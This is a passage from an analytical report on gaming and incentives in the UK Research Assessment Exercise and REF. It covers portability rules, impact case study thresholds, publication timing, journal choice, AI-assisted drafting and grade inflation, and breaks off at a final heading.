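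The survey and the staff records can both be accurate, because late hiring could have stopped while other kinds of game playing continued. Manville and colleagues defined game playing as tactics to maximise REF performance that may harm research or staff development, and their examples included exaggerated claims of impact as well as recruitment. They also asked about the REF's general influence, not whether the 2021 round was worse than the one before. In focus groups and the survey, some academics thought that the new rules on staff and outputs had helped reduce game playing, while others saw no effect.

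The answers also depended heavily on what people thought others were doing. Most respondents said the REF had not influenced their own research. Manville and colleagues found that academics' opinions lagged behind the rules and relied on hearsay from earlier rounds. The staff records are much better evidence of whether universities hired more professors before the 2020 count.

### Portability in REF 2029

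The argument over who should get credit for a paper continued anyway. Stern had expected that ending portability would help smaller institutions with strong teams, which had been targets for "poaching". A blogger at the science blog Occam's Typewriter welcomed the idea as "likely to lead to fewer abuses". The usual objection was that if papers stay behind when their author leaves, early-career researchers at the end of fixed-term contracts have less to offer their next employer.

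The funding bodies compromised in 2021 by letting both universities claim a paper. They went further for the next round, announcing the "substantive link" rule in December 2023 (Bournemouth University, *delay to the next research excellence framework ref exercise*, 2023).

| Round | Who may submit the papers of a researcher who moves |
|---|---|
| 2008 and 2014 | Only the employer on the census date |
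| 2021 | Both the old and the new employer |
| 2029 | A university that employed the author when the paper came out or while the research was under way |

According to REF 2029, the change is meant to encourage universities to hire people for their future work and to stop the "import" of staff whose papers the hiring university did nothing to support. Opponents wanted to keep the 2021 compromise. Wonkhe's *Portability within REF remains key to fairness* argued that the compromise had rightly recognised both the university that supported the research and the one investing in the researcher's future. In a *Joint letter*, subject associations asked the funding bodies to let past and present employers each claim a paper for an agreed number of years after publication.

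In December 2025, after a pause in preparations, the funding bodies made a small concession by allowing books and other long projects to move with their author for up to five years after publication. Flinders, in *REF2029 update*, saw that month's changes as a return towards REF 2021, but James Coe judged in Wonkhe that the portability rules had stayed "broadly the same". MeCCSA's *Notes arising from UoA33 subject association meetings March 2026* (2026) still included a promise to press the REF team about the rule's "negative impacts on careers". As Dementia Researcher explains, the final guidance of November 2026 confirms that a job creates no link to papers published before it began.

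This removes most of the reward for a late hire, but not all of it. A university that recruits a historian in October 2027 can still submit the book she published elsewhere in 2024. In other subjects, the gain now comes from unpublished work. If a chemist moves in January and her paper appears in March, the new university can claim it, provided she stays for 12 months. The old university can usually claim it too, because the research was under way there. A candidate with several papers close to publication is therefore worth more to a recruiting university than one whose papers have just come out, and has a reason to delay them until after the move.

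One-day-a-week research contracts also still qualify. A year on one is enough to link the university to anything the researcher publishes during that time. An earlier draft of the rules would have required further evidence, such as internal funding or work-in-progress talks, when a researcher left before the paper appeared. The funding bodies dropped that requirement in December 2025, according to the REF 2029 change log. The guidance still requires the university to have enabled the research, but the only proof needed is the employment record. A short part-time contract now brings in about one year's papers instead of six years' worth, so the incentive to offer one is weaker than in 2014.

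## Impact case studies and the thresholds that trigger them

In 2014 and 2021, a university that hired a professor could submit the professor's earlier papers, but it could not claim that research's effects outside academia. Universities instead gamed the impact rules by controlling how many case studies they had to submit.

The funding bodies added impact to the assessment in 2014. According to REF 2029 (2025), they wanted to recognise that universities can produce knowledge people can act on, and to account for how public research money benefits society. The REF counts almost any effect beyond academia, including effects on the economy, public policy, culture, health or the environment, but not influence on other academics' research.

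### How panels grade a case study

If engineers at a university develop a flood model and a council uses it to redesign its drains, the case study has to explain what the engineers found, how the council came to use it and who is better off. Panels grade the impact on its reach (how widely the effect spread) and its significance (how much difference it made), wherever in the world it happened. The research must also have made a "distinct and material contribution", meaning that without it the impact would have been much smaller or would not have happened. If the panel decides the research didn't meet this test, the case study is unclassified and earns nothing.

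Under the rules, universities should choose their strongest case studies rather than a representative sample. The impact grade therefore reflects a department's best cases and is weak evidence about its typical research. Two universities may both claim the same impact if research at each contributed to it.

Each case study counts heavily towards the score because units submit so few. Under the 2029 rules, a unit of 16 FTE submits 40 outputs and two case studies. Each output is worth about 1.4% of the total score, and each case study is worth 12.5%, about the same as nine outputs.

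### How the required number rises

The number of case studies rises in steps with the size of the unit. The table applies each round's rules to units of various sizes.

| Staff (FTE) | 2014 | 2021 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 18 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 45 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 70 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 100 | 11 | 8 | 6 |

The case study requirement looks much lighter after 2014 partly because more staff were counted. A department that submitted 20 selected staff in 2014 and matched the national increase of 46% would have submitted about 29 in 2021, and would have needed three case studies both times.

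At each threshold, a tiny increase in staff can cost a unit a lot of money. Suppose a unit in REF 2021 has two 4* case studies and a weaker third. With the funding weights of 4 and 1 used in the earlier examples, its impact funding changes as follows when it reaches 20 FTE and has to submit the third.

| Staff | Case studies | Quality weight | Impact funding units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9 | Two at 4* | 4.00 | 79.6 |
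| 20.0 | Two at 4*, one at 3* | 3.00 | 60.0 |
| 20.0 | Two at 4*, one at 2* | 2.67 | 53.3 |

If its third case study is rated 3*, the unit would have to grow to about 26.5 FTE to earn as much as it did at 19.9 FTE. Staying just under the threshold costs it only 0.5% of its funding for outputs. A unit with three 4* case studies loses no money by crossing the threshold, but it still has to write the third one. Universities spent an estimated £55 million on impact for REF 2014, about a quarter of the total cost of preparing their submissions, according to *Building on Success and Learning from Experience*.

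### Submissions just below a threshold

In both 2014 and 2021, far more submissions fell just below a threshold than just above one. This pattern, called bunching, suggests that people have adjusted a number to fit a rule. The research consultant Simon Kerridge, an adviser to the main panel for social sciences in REF 2021, analysed the submission sizes for the magazine Research Fortnight. In 2014, a quarter of all submissions were less than 1 FTE short of needing another case study, ten times as many as were up to 1 FTE above a threshold. The thresholds were 10 FTE apart, so a smooth spread of sizes would have put only about a tenth of submissions just below one.

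This was easy to arrange in 2014, when universities chose whom to submit. Kerridge thought fear of the unknown might also have played a part, since case studies were new. By 2021 they were familiar, and universities had to submit all their researchers. The funding bodies had also moved most of the thresholds. Yet a submission was more than seven times as likely to be just below a threshold as just above it. At the 20 FTE threshold, 81 submissions had between 19 and 19.99 FTE and 15 had between 20 and 20.99. At 35 FTE the ratio was 13 to 1.

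The natural size of departments does not easily explain this, because the peaks moved when the rules changed. The first two thresholds were 15 and 25 FTE in 2014 and 20 and 35 FTE in 2021, and submissions clustered below them both times.

To estimate how many submissions universities shifted, we have to assume what the sizes would have been without the rule. The simplest assumption is that sizes would have varied smoothly, with equal numbers in the 1-FTE ranges on either side of a threshold, and that every shifted submission came from the upper range and ended up in the lower one. If B submissions are just below the threshold and A just above it, the number shifted is

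D = (B − A) ÷ 2

At the 20 FTE line this gives (81 − 15) ÷ 2 = 33. Each range would have held 48 submissions, so universities moved 33 of the 48 that belonged just above the line, or 69%. In general, if r is the ratio of B to A, the share moved is

(r − 1) ÷ (r + 1)

| Threshold | Ratio below to above | Estimated share moved |
|---|---|---|
| All, 2014 | 10 | 82% |
| All, 2021 | just over 7 | 75% |
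| 20 FTE, 2021 | 5.4 | 69% |
| 35 FTE, 2021 | 13 | 86% |

By this estimate, ending staff selection barely reduced the practice among units near a threshold. Spacing the thresholds more widely may have helped more, because it left fewer units near a threshold.

The estimate is not very sensitive to the shape of the distribution, which would change little over a range of 2 FTE. It depends more on where the extra submissions came from. Some units may have shrunk from 22 FTE, or hired people to grow from 18 to 19.9. If so, universities adjusted more than 33 submissions around the 20 FTE line, though fewer of them came from just above it.

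The number of posts involved may still have been small. If the 33 submissions would otherwise have been spread evenly between 20 and 21 FTE, each had to lose an average of about half a post to fall below the threshold, for a total of roughly 17 full-time posts across the country.

### How units stayed below the line

Kerridge lists several ways a university could have stayed below a case study threshold under the all-staff rule. It could have taken research out of someone's contract, a practice already familiar from the wider move to teaching-only posts. It could have persuaded someone to work fewer hours. In a department of 20 full-time staff, one person going part-time is enough to avoid a third case study. At worst, someone could have lost their job before the census date. Kerridge feared that the new rule had made things worse for the people affected, since in 2014 they "only" suffered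 the stigma of being left out of the submission.

UK Research and Innovation gave a more innocent explanation. Its spokesperson told Research Professional News that subjects overlap, so universities had some choice about which unit to put a researcher in. The spokesperson also said the funding bodies had approved each university's process for deciding who counted as a researcher and had audited the decisions.

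Suppose a university's sociology unit has 20.4 FTE and its law unit has 28. If the university moves a half-time criminologist from sociology to law, sociology drops to 19.9 and needs two case studies instead of three. Law rises to 28.5 and still needs three. The university now needs one fewer case study, although nobody's job has changed. If it made the move for that reason, this is gaming, because the impact score goes up while the research stays the same, even though only competing universities are harmed.

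Submission sizes cannot show which of these methods was most common. Kerridge suggests checking HESA's staff records, which would show changes in contracts and hours. Until someone does, the figures are strong evidence that universities managed the size of their units, but weak evidence that this harmed anyone's career.

### The thresholds for 2029

REF 2029 keeps the stepped thresholds. A unit with 10 FTE needs at least two case studies, rising to three at 20, four at 40, five at 60, six at 90, seven at 120 and eight at 170, plus one for every further 50. The REF team published these numbers in December 2025. Angharad Roberts (2026), in *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives*, lists no change to them in the final rules of November 2026.

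Larger units now have fewer thresholds, but small ones have a new one at 10 FTE. Below that size, a unit may submit one case study or two. A unit of 9.9 FTE with one 4* case study and one 2* would submit only the first and have a perfect impact profile. At 10 FTE it would have to submit both, and its impact funding would fall by almost half. If a unit's existing k case studies are all 4* and the next one earns nothing, its quality weight falls by 1/(k + 1), which is a half at 10 FTE, a third at 20, a quarter at 40 and an eighth at 170. Letting small units submit one case study spares them from writing a weak second one, but it also creates the steepest drop in the system.

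Averaging staff numbers over two years makes last-minute adjustments harder. A unit that averaged 20.3 FTE in 2025–26 has to average less than 19.7 in 2026–27 to stay under 20 overall. But the university knows the first year's figure and can plan the second year around it. It can also move staff between overlapping subjects, even for the first year, because it may amend the unit of assessment in that year's record. The rule therefore does more to discourage contract changes than to stop universities moving staff between units on paper.

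### Research below 2*

Through REF 2021, the research behind a case study had to be of at least 2* quality. For REF 2029, it only has to meet the REF's definition of research. The funding bodies dropped the quality requirement because they thought it was burdensome and excluded valuable local research. The National Co-ordinating Centre for Public Engagement, which helps universities work with the public, also expects the change to open the exercise to more local and collaborative projects (*Supporting your preparations for REF 2029*, 2025).

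The change could reduce bunching, because a unit with more projects to choose from is more likely to find a strong extra case study. It also lets a university earn the top impact grade for research that would earn no funding as an output. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the impact score is for. If a modest survey of local housing leads a council to repair 5,000 damp homes, the tenants benefit even if the survey is not original. But the panel now relies more heavily on the university's account of how the survey led to the repairs.

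### Writing the case study

A case study can run to 2,200 words, with a suggested 1,500 for the impact itself. Panels have to judge it on what it contains, without following up references or relying on what they already know. A university may list up to ten outside sources that support its claims, but these are used only for audit. The REF team audits a proportion of case studies, and a panel can ask for an audit if it has doubts. The template has no section for evidence against a claim, so an author can leave out a failed trial or a dissatisfied user without writing anything false.

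Under these conditions, universities benefit from writing case studies to suit the panel. At a January briefing, NCCPE (2026) gave them a "REF-appropriate logic frame" for doing so and advised them to "make the underpinning research work harder". Such advice may help them explain a real effect clearly, but it may also help them make a weak link between research and impact sound strong.

Universities also respond to what the template leaves out. The REF team learned from its consultation that some units had held back potentially excellent case studies about work with the public because the form did not specifically ask about it. In June 2023 the funding bodies planned to add a criterion for the rigour of such engagement and an impact statement for each unit, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Engagement and Impact*. By December 2025 they had chosen instead to encourage case study authors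 to discuss engagement within the existing template. Cross (2025), in *Next steps on REF 2029*, lists the separate impact statement among the parts they removed.

### Generative AI in drafting

The 2029 round will be the first in which universities can use large language models to write their submissions. Richard Watermeyer and colleagues studied 16 universities and found wide but mostly quiet use of generative AI to prepare for the REF, according to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector assess*. Some universities used it to look for evidence of impact and help write about it. In the same project's survey of nearly 400 academics and professional staff, most respondents strongly opposed every use of AI in the REF that they were asked about. Help with case studies had the most support, at only 23%.

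Some universities now have written policies on using AI to prepare for the REF. LSE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in REF Preparations* allows staff to use it to generate first drafts or outlines of case studies. The University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation* permits AI for refining and editing case studies, but leaves decisions about quality and selection to the university's REF groups.

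National rules have developed more slowly. When UKRI set its policy on AI in grant applications, the REF's director, Rebecca Fairbairn, said it would inform a policy for REF 2029 (UKRI's *Use of generative AI in application preparation and assessment*). The impact guidance of December 2025 did not mention AI. According to Roberts, the final rules limit AI in the assessment process to internal administration, so people will still grade the case studies. Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026) reports that Catriona Firth of Research England called the REF "not the place to experiment" with AI tools.

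Nobody can know whether AI-written case studies score better until the results appear in December 2029. AI could narrow the gap between universities, since the newer ones have less money for REF preparation and their staff are more enthusiastic about using AI. But Watermeyer and colleagues found that the benefit also depends on resources and local expertise, which favours universities that can build their own tools. If every university's case studies end up equally well written, panels will have to rely more on the facts.

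Those facts may be difficult to check. In Times Higher Education's *Fears over ‘polishing’ of REF statements spark audit calls* (2026), a Russell Group professor worried that AI would make universities' statements about their research environment indistinguishable. Simon Green, a pro vice-chancellor at the University of Salford, expected misrepresentation in them to be "hard to prove" unless an audit found a technical breach. Case studies are easier to audit because outside sources have to support their claims. An auditor can ask the council whether it used the engineers' flood model, but would find it much harder to establish whether the council would have redesigned its drains anyway.

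## Changes in what researchers publish and when

Panels read the submitted publications, so a university has less opportunity to exaggerate their quality than to exaggerate the claims in its own case studies. Researchers still changed what they published, and when, as the rules changed.

### Counts, journals and co-authors

In 2008 the bibliometrician Henk Moed published a study of almost 20 years of UK science. *How does research evaluation impact educational research?* (Marques, Powell and colleagues, 2017) summarises his finding that scientists behaved differently before each of three assessment exercises. The table compares their behaviour with the rules, most of which Moore, Newman and colleagues (2002) describe in *Productivity Effects of Research Assessment Exercises*.

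| Exercise | What universities had to report | What UK scientists did beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Total publications, plus details of two per person | Published many more articles |
| 1996 | Four publications per person, and no total | Published more in journals with high citation rates |
| 2001 | Four publications per person | Wrote more papers with co-authors |

Moed thought that universities encouraged co-authorship in the late 1990s so they could submit more staff for assessment. The researchers did not write more papers in total, but a joint paper could help several of them reach four papers each. Several universities could also submit the same paper if each employed one of its authors. In 2008, twelve universities submitted the same article from *Nature*.

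The timing fits, but it is weak evidence of cause. The funding council issued the rules in March 1992 and closed the exercise in June, so scientists can't have written many extra articles in response. But they may have expected a request for totals, because the 1989 round had also included one. The third pattern is harder to attribute to the rules, because the number of publications requested per person was four in both 1996 and 2001. International collaboration was also growing in many countries at the time.

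Moore and colleagues looked for the effect in individual careers. They collected the CVs of 158 economists at UK universities and compared how much each person published before and after the exercises of 1986 to 1996. Their model was

P = Xβ + δR + ε

where P is a person's average number of papers a year, X contains experience and the department's rating, and R is 1 after an exercise and 0 before it. The term δ is the change that experience does not explain, and ε is everything else. For papers in good journals, δ was positive after every exercise but never statistically significant. Output did rise over the four exercises together, though anything else that made economists publish more in the 1990s would have looked the same.

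The increase came mainly from people who had published less than the exercise required. This suggests that the quota mattered, although people who publish little for a few years often publish more in the next few anyway. Economists in the top departments published more in the better journals, while those elsewhere published more in other outlets.

Banal-Estanol, Jofre-Bonet and colleagues (2023) provide stronger evidence in *Performance-based research funding*, which compared British universities with American ones, which had no national assessment exercise. They found that REF 2014 raised the quantity and quality of universities' research but not the output of individual authors. The improvement looks more like the result of hiring than of harder work.

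### The rush before the deadline

In *Short-term incentives of research evaluations*, Groen-Xu, Bös and colleagues (2023) studied 3,597,272 publications by UK researchers to find out whether people hurry to finish papers just before a deadline, which averages over several years can't show. Papers published shortly before the deadlines received fewer citations and appeared in journals with lower impact factors (the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles). Both trends reversed abruptly after each deadline.

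The differences between papers published before and after a deadline were fairly small. *The REF is ruining UK research* (Groen-Xu and Coveney, 2023) reports that researchers published 4% more journal papers before a deadline than in the years after it, and that the pre-deadline papers received 5% fewer citations each over the next five years. The much larger numbers people usually quote come from an earlier version of the research, described in *Looming REF deadlines lead to a rush in publication* (Groen-Xu, Teixeira and colleagues, 2018).

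| | 2018 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Publications studied | About 400,000 that universities submitted in 2008 and 2014 | 3,597,272 by UK researchers |
| Extra publications before a deadline | 35% | 4% (journal papers) |
| Fewer citations per paper | 12% | 5% |

The first figure is the increase in publications that universities chose to submit, and they tend to choose recent ones. Times Higher Education's *REF cycles ‘force academics to rush out poorer quality research’* (2018) reported it simply as a 35% increase in publications. One reader who had helped prepare a REF 2021 submission commented that researchers often put forward only their latest papers, even if they had written good ones earlier.

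Even with the smaller effect, researchers published 4% more papers before a deadline than after it, but each earned 5% fewer citations, so total citations were about 1% lower. The papers published before a deadline were also more likely to be retracted, and they appeared in journals whose articles go out of date sooner.

Steven Hill, then head of research policy at the English funding council, objected to the 2018 version because researchers submit their most cited papers and know more about the citations of older ones. A paper from 2008 had several years to gather citations before the 2014 exercise, while a paper from late 2007 had almost no time before the 2008 exercise. The submitted papers from 2008 would therefore be better cited than those from late 2007 even if nobody had rushed to publish.

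Groen-Xu, Teixeira and colleagues replied that papers published just before the deadline also appeared in lower-impact journals, and that researchers know a journal's standing from the start. This is only a partial answer, because someone who picks well-cited papers will usually pick papers from well-cited journals too. The 2023 study is a better answer because it was not limited to papers that universities had chosen to submit. It still showed a fall in citations, but less than half as large.

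The sudden reversals and a comparison with researchers' years abroad make the deadlines by far the most likely cause of the pattern. Research could also come in natural cycles, as people finish one long project and start the next. But the 2023 study followed the same researchers in years they spent outside the UK, and according to Queen Mary University of London's *REF pushes academics to churn out lower quality research, new study shows*, they published more steadily there. People who move abroad may not be typical, but a personal cycle should have continued after they moved. It would also have had to match British exercises that were five, seven and then six years apart.

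### How long a cycle should be

The 2018 study found that the rush was strongest in slow-moving fields such as history, and stronger for books than for papers. Groen-Xu said that a deadline every five years may matter little in computer science but can be "really disruptive" for projects that take longer. Researchers with too little time stick to safe topics and easier journals, while those with too much may slack off or keep failing projects going. The right interval therefore differs by field, and Groen-Xu and colleagues suggested assessment cycles of different lengths.

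In Britain's 1992 and 1996 research assessments, the arts and humanities could submit work from one or two years further back than other subjects. *Publication patterns in research underpinning impact in REF2014* (Digital Science, 2016), which covers 921,254 outputs from five exercises, found that this made little difference to the dates of the work they submitted. In 1996, every broad subject group still favoured recent publications. But the extra years only lengthened the period that counted, without changing the deadline or the time until the next exercise.

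Scientists and engineers later spread their choices more evenly over time, while researchers in the humanities and social sciences did not. Digital Science, a research technology company, thinks this was because citation data had become widely available and scientists and engineers had started using it to choose papers. New papers have few citations, so choosing by citations favors older ones.

### From books and reports to articles

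Over the same period, universities submitted fewer books and conference papers and more journal articles. The table shows articles as a percentage of all submitted outputs, using figures from *Evolving Document Patterns in UK Research Assessment Cycles* (Adams, Gurney and colleagues, 2020).

| | 1996 | 2001 | 2008 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 90% | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Engineering | 57% | 78% | 95% | 91% |
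| Social science | 49% | 65% | 76% | 82% |
| Humanities and arts | 30% | 32% | 32% | 40% |

No panel ever advised universities to prefer articles, but universities could study the results, as some economists did. Moore and colleagues cite a 1995 analysis of the 1992 ratings, which found that refereed articles were the only kind of publication with a significant effect on them.

Marques and colleagues found that articles rose from 57% of education research outputs in 2001 to 77% in 2014, mostly replacing books and chapters. In 2008, the education panel noted the move away from books and said people might see it as "encouraged by RAE requirements". The share of staff that departments submitted also fell from 36% to 25%, so part of the change may have come from leaving out people who wrote books.

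Universities can change what they submit without researchers changing what they write. Conference papers fell from 31% of submitted engineering outputs in 1996 to 2% in 2008, but Adams and Gurney (2014), in *Evidence for excellence*, think engineers mostly changed what they submitted. It would be extraordinary for working habits to change that much in 12 years, and many engineers published the same work as both a conference paper and a journal article, so they could submit the journal version.

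Each 2014 case study had to list the research behind it, so these references can be compared with the outputs that universities submitted for grading. In the social sciences, reports and other less conventional publications made up 15% of the references but only 2% of the outputs. Most of the references dated from the same six years as the outputs, though some were older. When universities had to show which research had been useful outside academia, they listed many reports that they would not have risked submitting for grading.

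Still, some of the change in the social sciences was probably in what researchers wrote. Digital Science notes that social scientists were already forming larger teams, for which articles were more convenient than books, and wanted more readers abroad. Marques and colleagues also point to growth in articles in several other European countries. These trends would have increased the share of articles even without the RAE, though the RAE may have sped them up.

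### Journal names and panel grades

Universities also favoured famous journals, even when they had better evidence of a paper's influence. For the 2008 exercise, they submitted 1,510 items from *Nature*, although UK authors had published only 1,266 research articles there in the period. Several universities sometimes submitted the same paper, and some items were letters, editorials or corrections. Adams and Gurney could match the submissions to only 740 different papers. More than 100 of these had received less than a quarter of the average citations for *Nature* papers published at the same time. Some of their authors could have submitted better-cited work from other journals.

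This suggests that the authors expected the journal's name to impress the panel. It does not prove that they chose badly, because citations are also an imperfect guide to quality.

Kelly and Burrows, in *Measuring the Value of Sociology?*, tested how well such signals predicted grades. They scored all 39 sociology submissions to the 2008 exercise, with weights of 9 for work at 4*, 3 for 3* and 1 for 2*. Three simple measures explained 83% of the variance in scores between departments.

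| Measure | Standardised effect |
|---|---|
| Number of outputs submitted (logarithm) | 0.53 |
| Research council income per person (logarithm) | 0.37 |
| Share of articles in the top quarter of journals | 0.37 |

The effects are in standard deviations, which measure how widely departments differ. If two departments match on size and income but one is a standard deviation higher on journals, its predicted score is 0.37 standard deviations higher, or about 0.4 points. The average score was 2.6.

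The 83% figure probably overstates how well the measures would work elsewhere. Kelly and Burrows tried many measures on only 39 cases and kept the best predictors, which will have picked up some chance patterns. They also ranked journals partly by how often British sociologists had submitted articles from them for assessment, so the ranking reflected local taste as well as standing. It put *Sociology* first and the *American Sociological Review* ninth, although the American journal's articles were over four times as influential by citations.

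The result also does not show that panel members looked at the journal instead of reading the article. The scores covered whole submissions, and a quarter of each score came from the research environment and signs of esteem, such as prizes and editorships. The panel counted research income as evidence of environment, which helps explain why income predicted the scores.

Kelly and Burrows offer another explanation, that the exercise was "peer review of prior peer review". Referees had already judged the articles for journals and the grant applications for research councils. If those referees and the panel could all recognise good sociology, their judgements would agree without anyone copying. But the panel could have trusted the earlier referees, or the panel and the referees could have favoured the same established departments. A department's 2001 grade alone explained 76% of the variance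 in 2008 results, which could reflect either lasting quality or reputation.

Separating these explanations would require comparing the grades of similar papers in different journals, but the published results give only percentages for each submission. Which explanation is true hardly matters to a university, because if articles in certain journals tend to get high grades, it can use the journal to guess the grade and press its staff to publish in those journals.

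### Attempts to weaken these incentives

The funding bodies made their clearest change in 1996, when, to stress quality over quantity, they stopped asking for total publications. Moed's results suggest that scientists responded by aiming for better journals. That was closer to what the funders wanted, but it gave researchers a new signal to pursue, the standing of the journal. Countries that pay universities by the paper have found it harder to stop counting papers.

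The REF later barred panels from using journal impact factors. As Bournemouth University explained to its staff, the 2021 rules did not distinguish between outputs by type, place of publication or publisher. Universities could also ask for a long work, such as a book, to count as two outputs, an option available since 2008.

There is little sign that this changed what universities submitted. In an exploratory comparison of the 2001, 2008 and 2014 exercises, Digital Science found that universities favoured high-impact journals throughout, and that this preference neither grew nor faded. Books fell from 19% of social science outputs in 2008 to 16% in 2014 despite the option of double weight, though these figures count a double-weighted book only once.

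REF 2021's *Overview report by Main Panel C and Sub-panels 13 to 24* (2022) says that articles were still the largest category of output in the social sciences and that requests for double weight increased. The panel found 3* and 4* work in a very wide range of journals. This is some evidence that a paper did not need a famous journal to do well, but it comes from the panel itself and does not show whether publishing in one still helped.

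In 2021, the REF replaced the quota of four publications for most people with an average across each unit. This change had a different purpose, but it was the one most likely to reduce the rush to publish before the deadline. Under the quota, anyone with three publications had a strong reason to finish another in time, whereas the average let a colleague make up the difference. Groen-Xu and colleagues predicted in 2018 that the change would help, but their 2023 study covers deadlines only up to 2014, so it can't show whether they were right. REF 2029 goes further by dropping the minimum for each person, but a paper published after the deadline will still miss the round.

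## Rising grades and the funding formula

Whenever two successive British exercises have used the same grading scale, universities have scored higher on the second. Some of the gain came from tactics like those described above, and some probably came from better research. The budget did not grow to match, so the funding bodies repeatedly cut the amount they paid for a given grade.

### One grade for a whole department

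The 1992 exercise graded departments from 1 to 5. In 1996 the funding bodies split grade 3 into 3b and the higher 3a, and added 5* above 5, making seven grades. They used the same scale in 2001. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Research Assessment Exercise* (2004) gives the definitions. A 5* department had reached international excellence in more than half of its submitted work, and a 5 department in up to half. For a 4, virtually all the work had to be of national excellence, and for a 3a, more than two-thirds.

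Critics called the grade boundaries "cliff edges" because a few papers could change a whole department's funding rate. In 2001–02, a department rated 5 earned 50% more per head than one rated 4. Besides leaving people out, a university could move weaker researchers into a department safely above a boundary to raise the grade of the one they left.

### More top grades than the budget could cover

In 2001, 55% of the researchers assessed were in submissions rated 5 or 5*, and 80% were in submissions rated in the top three of the seven grades. The minister Alan Johnson told Parliament that the volume of top-rated research had "sharply increased" in that round (Hansard, 2003). The Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE) needed an extra £206 million to fund the new grades at the old rates. The government gave it £30 million, leaving a shortfall of £176 million, nearly a fifth of the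 council's research funding for 2002–03.

HEFCE protected funding for the top-rated departments by cutting funding for those rated lower. The weights in this table come from HEFCE's *Recurrent grants for 2003-04* (2003), which scaled the old weights so that 5* has the same weight in both years.

| Grade | Weight, 2001–02 | Weight, 2003–04 | Change in average funding rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5* | 3.357 | 3.357 | +5% |
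| 5 | 2.798 | 2.793 | +5% |
| 4 | 1.865 | 1 | −42% |
| 3a | 1.243 | 0 | −100% |
| 3b | 0.829 | 0 | −100% |
| 2 and 1 | 0 | 0 | |

The 5% increases only kept up with inflation. Goddard (2003) calculated in *Funding allocations* that about two-fifths of the academics who had taken part in the 2001 exercise were in departments whose funding would fall. HEFCE also shared out £20 million among departments that had earned a 5* in both 1996 and 2001, in effect creating an eighth grade after the exercise was over. The campaign group Save British Science (SBS) objected in *Funding excellence and potential wherever it is found* (2003) to criteria that "were not known at the time of the assessment".

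The new weights balanced HEFCE's budget, but they also widened the funding gaps between grades. This gave universities more reason to leave staff out of their submissions, a practice that had helped to unbalance the budget in the first place. A department that could rise from a 4 to a 5 by leaving people out could now omit up to 64% of its staff and still gain money, compared with a third at the old rates. Grade 4 was now the lowest grade that received any funding. Radcliffe explains in *The history and future of QR funding for research* that submitting one researcher too many could cost a department its entire QR grant until the next exercise, so universities put a lot of effort into modelling where the grade boundaries would fall.

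### The Roberts review

In June 2002 the funding bodies asked Gareth Roberts, president of Wolfson College, Oxford, to review the system. Roberts reported in May 2003 that gaining or losing a grade mattered so much that "institutions have an incentive to play games", as quoted in The Independent. He proposed replacing the single grade with a quality profile of three starred levels. The funding bodies agreed and added a fourth level, as the Royal Society had urged.

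With a profile, a department whose internationally excellent work grows from 49% to 51% of the total gets slightly more money instead of jumping to a new rate. The funding bodies also expected profiles to reveal excellent work in weak departments and to stop departments from leaving out established researchers, but departments still submitted selectively in 2014. Profiles did make the jumps in funding much smaller, because crossing a grade threshold now changed the funding for a single paper rather than a whole department.

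Roberts also suggested limiting the rise in grades directly, by setting in advance the proportion of top grades that each subject could receive. Universities objected, according to Times Higher Education's *'Don't ration top-rate grade'* (2003). One said it would "defeat the purpose of peer review". Biology, despite its strong international reputation, might have ended up with about as many top-rated centres as nursing. Rationing would also have prevented the grades from showing whether British research as a whole was improving. But without it, the funding bodies had a fixed budget and no limit on the number of top grades.

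### From 14% to 36%

The share of outputs rated 4* more than doubled over the first three exercises to use the new scale. The 2021 figure comes from Harris and colleagues, and the earlier figures come from *Building on Success and Learning from Experience*.

| Share of outputs | 2008 | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4* | 14% | 22% | 36% |
| 3* | 37% | 50% | 46% |
| 2* or below | 49% | 28% | 17% |

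Some of this improvement was probably real. The Stern review cites an analysis by the publisher Elsevier in which the UK's share of the world's most cited 1% of articles rose from 11% in 1996 to 16% in 2012. This measure is independent of the panels, but it rose more slowly than their grades. It grew by 45% in 16 years, while the 4* share grew by 57% between 2008 and 2014. The two aren't strictly comparable, because a country's citation share also depends on how well other countries do. The citation figures also stop in 2012, so they can't be used to check the biggest jump, in 2021.

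Selection, the most obvious explanation for that jump, can't account for all of it. The lower output requirement let universities drop their weaker papers, which would raise the share of papers graded 4* but not the number. Panels graded about 191,000 outputs in 2014, and Bekhradnia, Hillman and colleagues put the 2021 total at 185,594 in *Research Evaluation*. The number at 4* therefore rose from roughly 43,000 to 67,000.

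Some of those 24,000 extra papers could have come from researchers who had more 4* work than the old rules let them submit. Someone with five 4* papers could enter only four in 2014 but all five in 2021. Each of these people should already have supplied four of the 43,000, so there can't have been more than about 11,000 of them. If the research itself was no better, most of the other 13,000 papers would have to come from the 24,000 or so additional researchers that universities submitted in 2021, or about one paper for every two people. That is possible, since the old quota kept out people who had written one or two excellent papers and little else, and it would mean that universities left a great deal of world-leading work out of the 2014 exercise.

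Between 2008 and 2014 the quota stayed at four, but universities may have become more selective about which researchers they submitted. Anthony Kelly, in *The end of the line*, found that the number of education researchers submitted fell by 24%, from 1,903 to 1,446, before rising to 2,168 under the all-staff rule.

Universities may also have got better at guessing which papers a panel would favour. Nobody has measured how much this contributed. It would be hard to separate from the effect of the rules, because a larger choice of papers also makes good guesses more valuable.

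Panels may also have become more generous. Panel members come largely from the subjects they grade, and low grades make a subject look weak. The statistician Firth (2010) noticed that some 2008 panels gave many more 4* grades for research environment and esteem than for outputs. This suggests that the standard for "world-leading" was flexible, but doesn't show that it loosened over time. To test that, a funding body could slip some papers from the previous round into the next one and see whether they got higher grades. For 2029, all four main panels have agreed on the same quality definitions for the first time, according to REF 2029. That should help keep grades consistent across subjects, but it won't make the 2029 grades comparable with those of 2021.

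England's formula limits the damage a lenient panel can do. UKRI divides the budget among the four main panels in the proportions set after REF 2014. If the medical panels give more 4* grades, each of those grades brings in less money and the humanities lose nothing. But subjects under the same main panel share a budget, so a generous history panel could still take money from philosophy.

### What a 4* grade is worth

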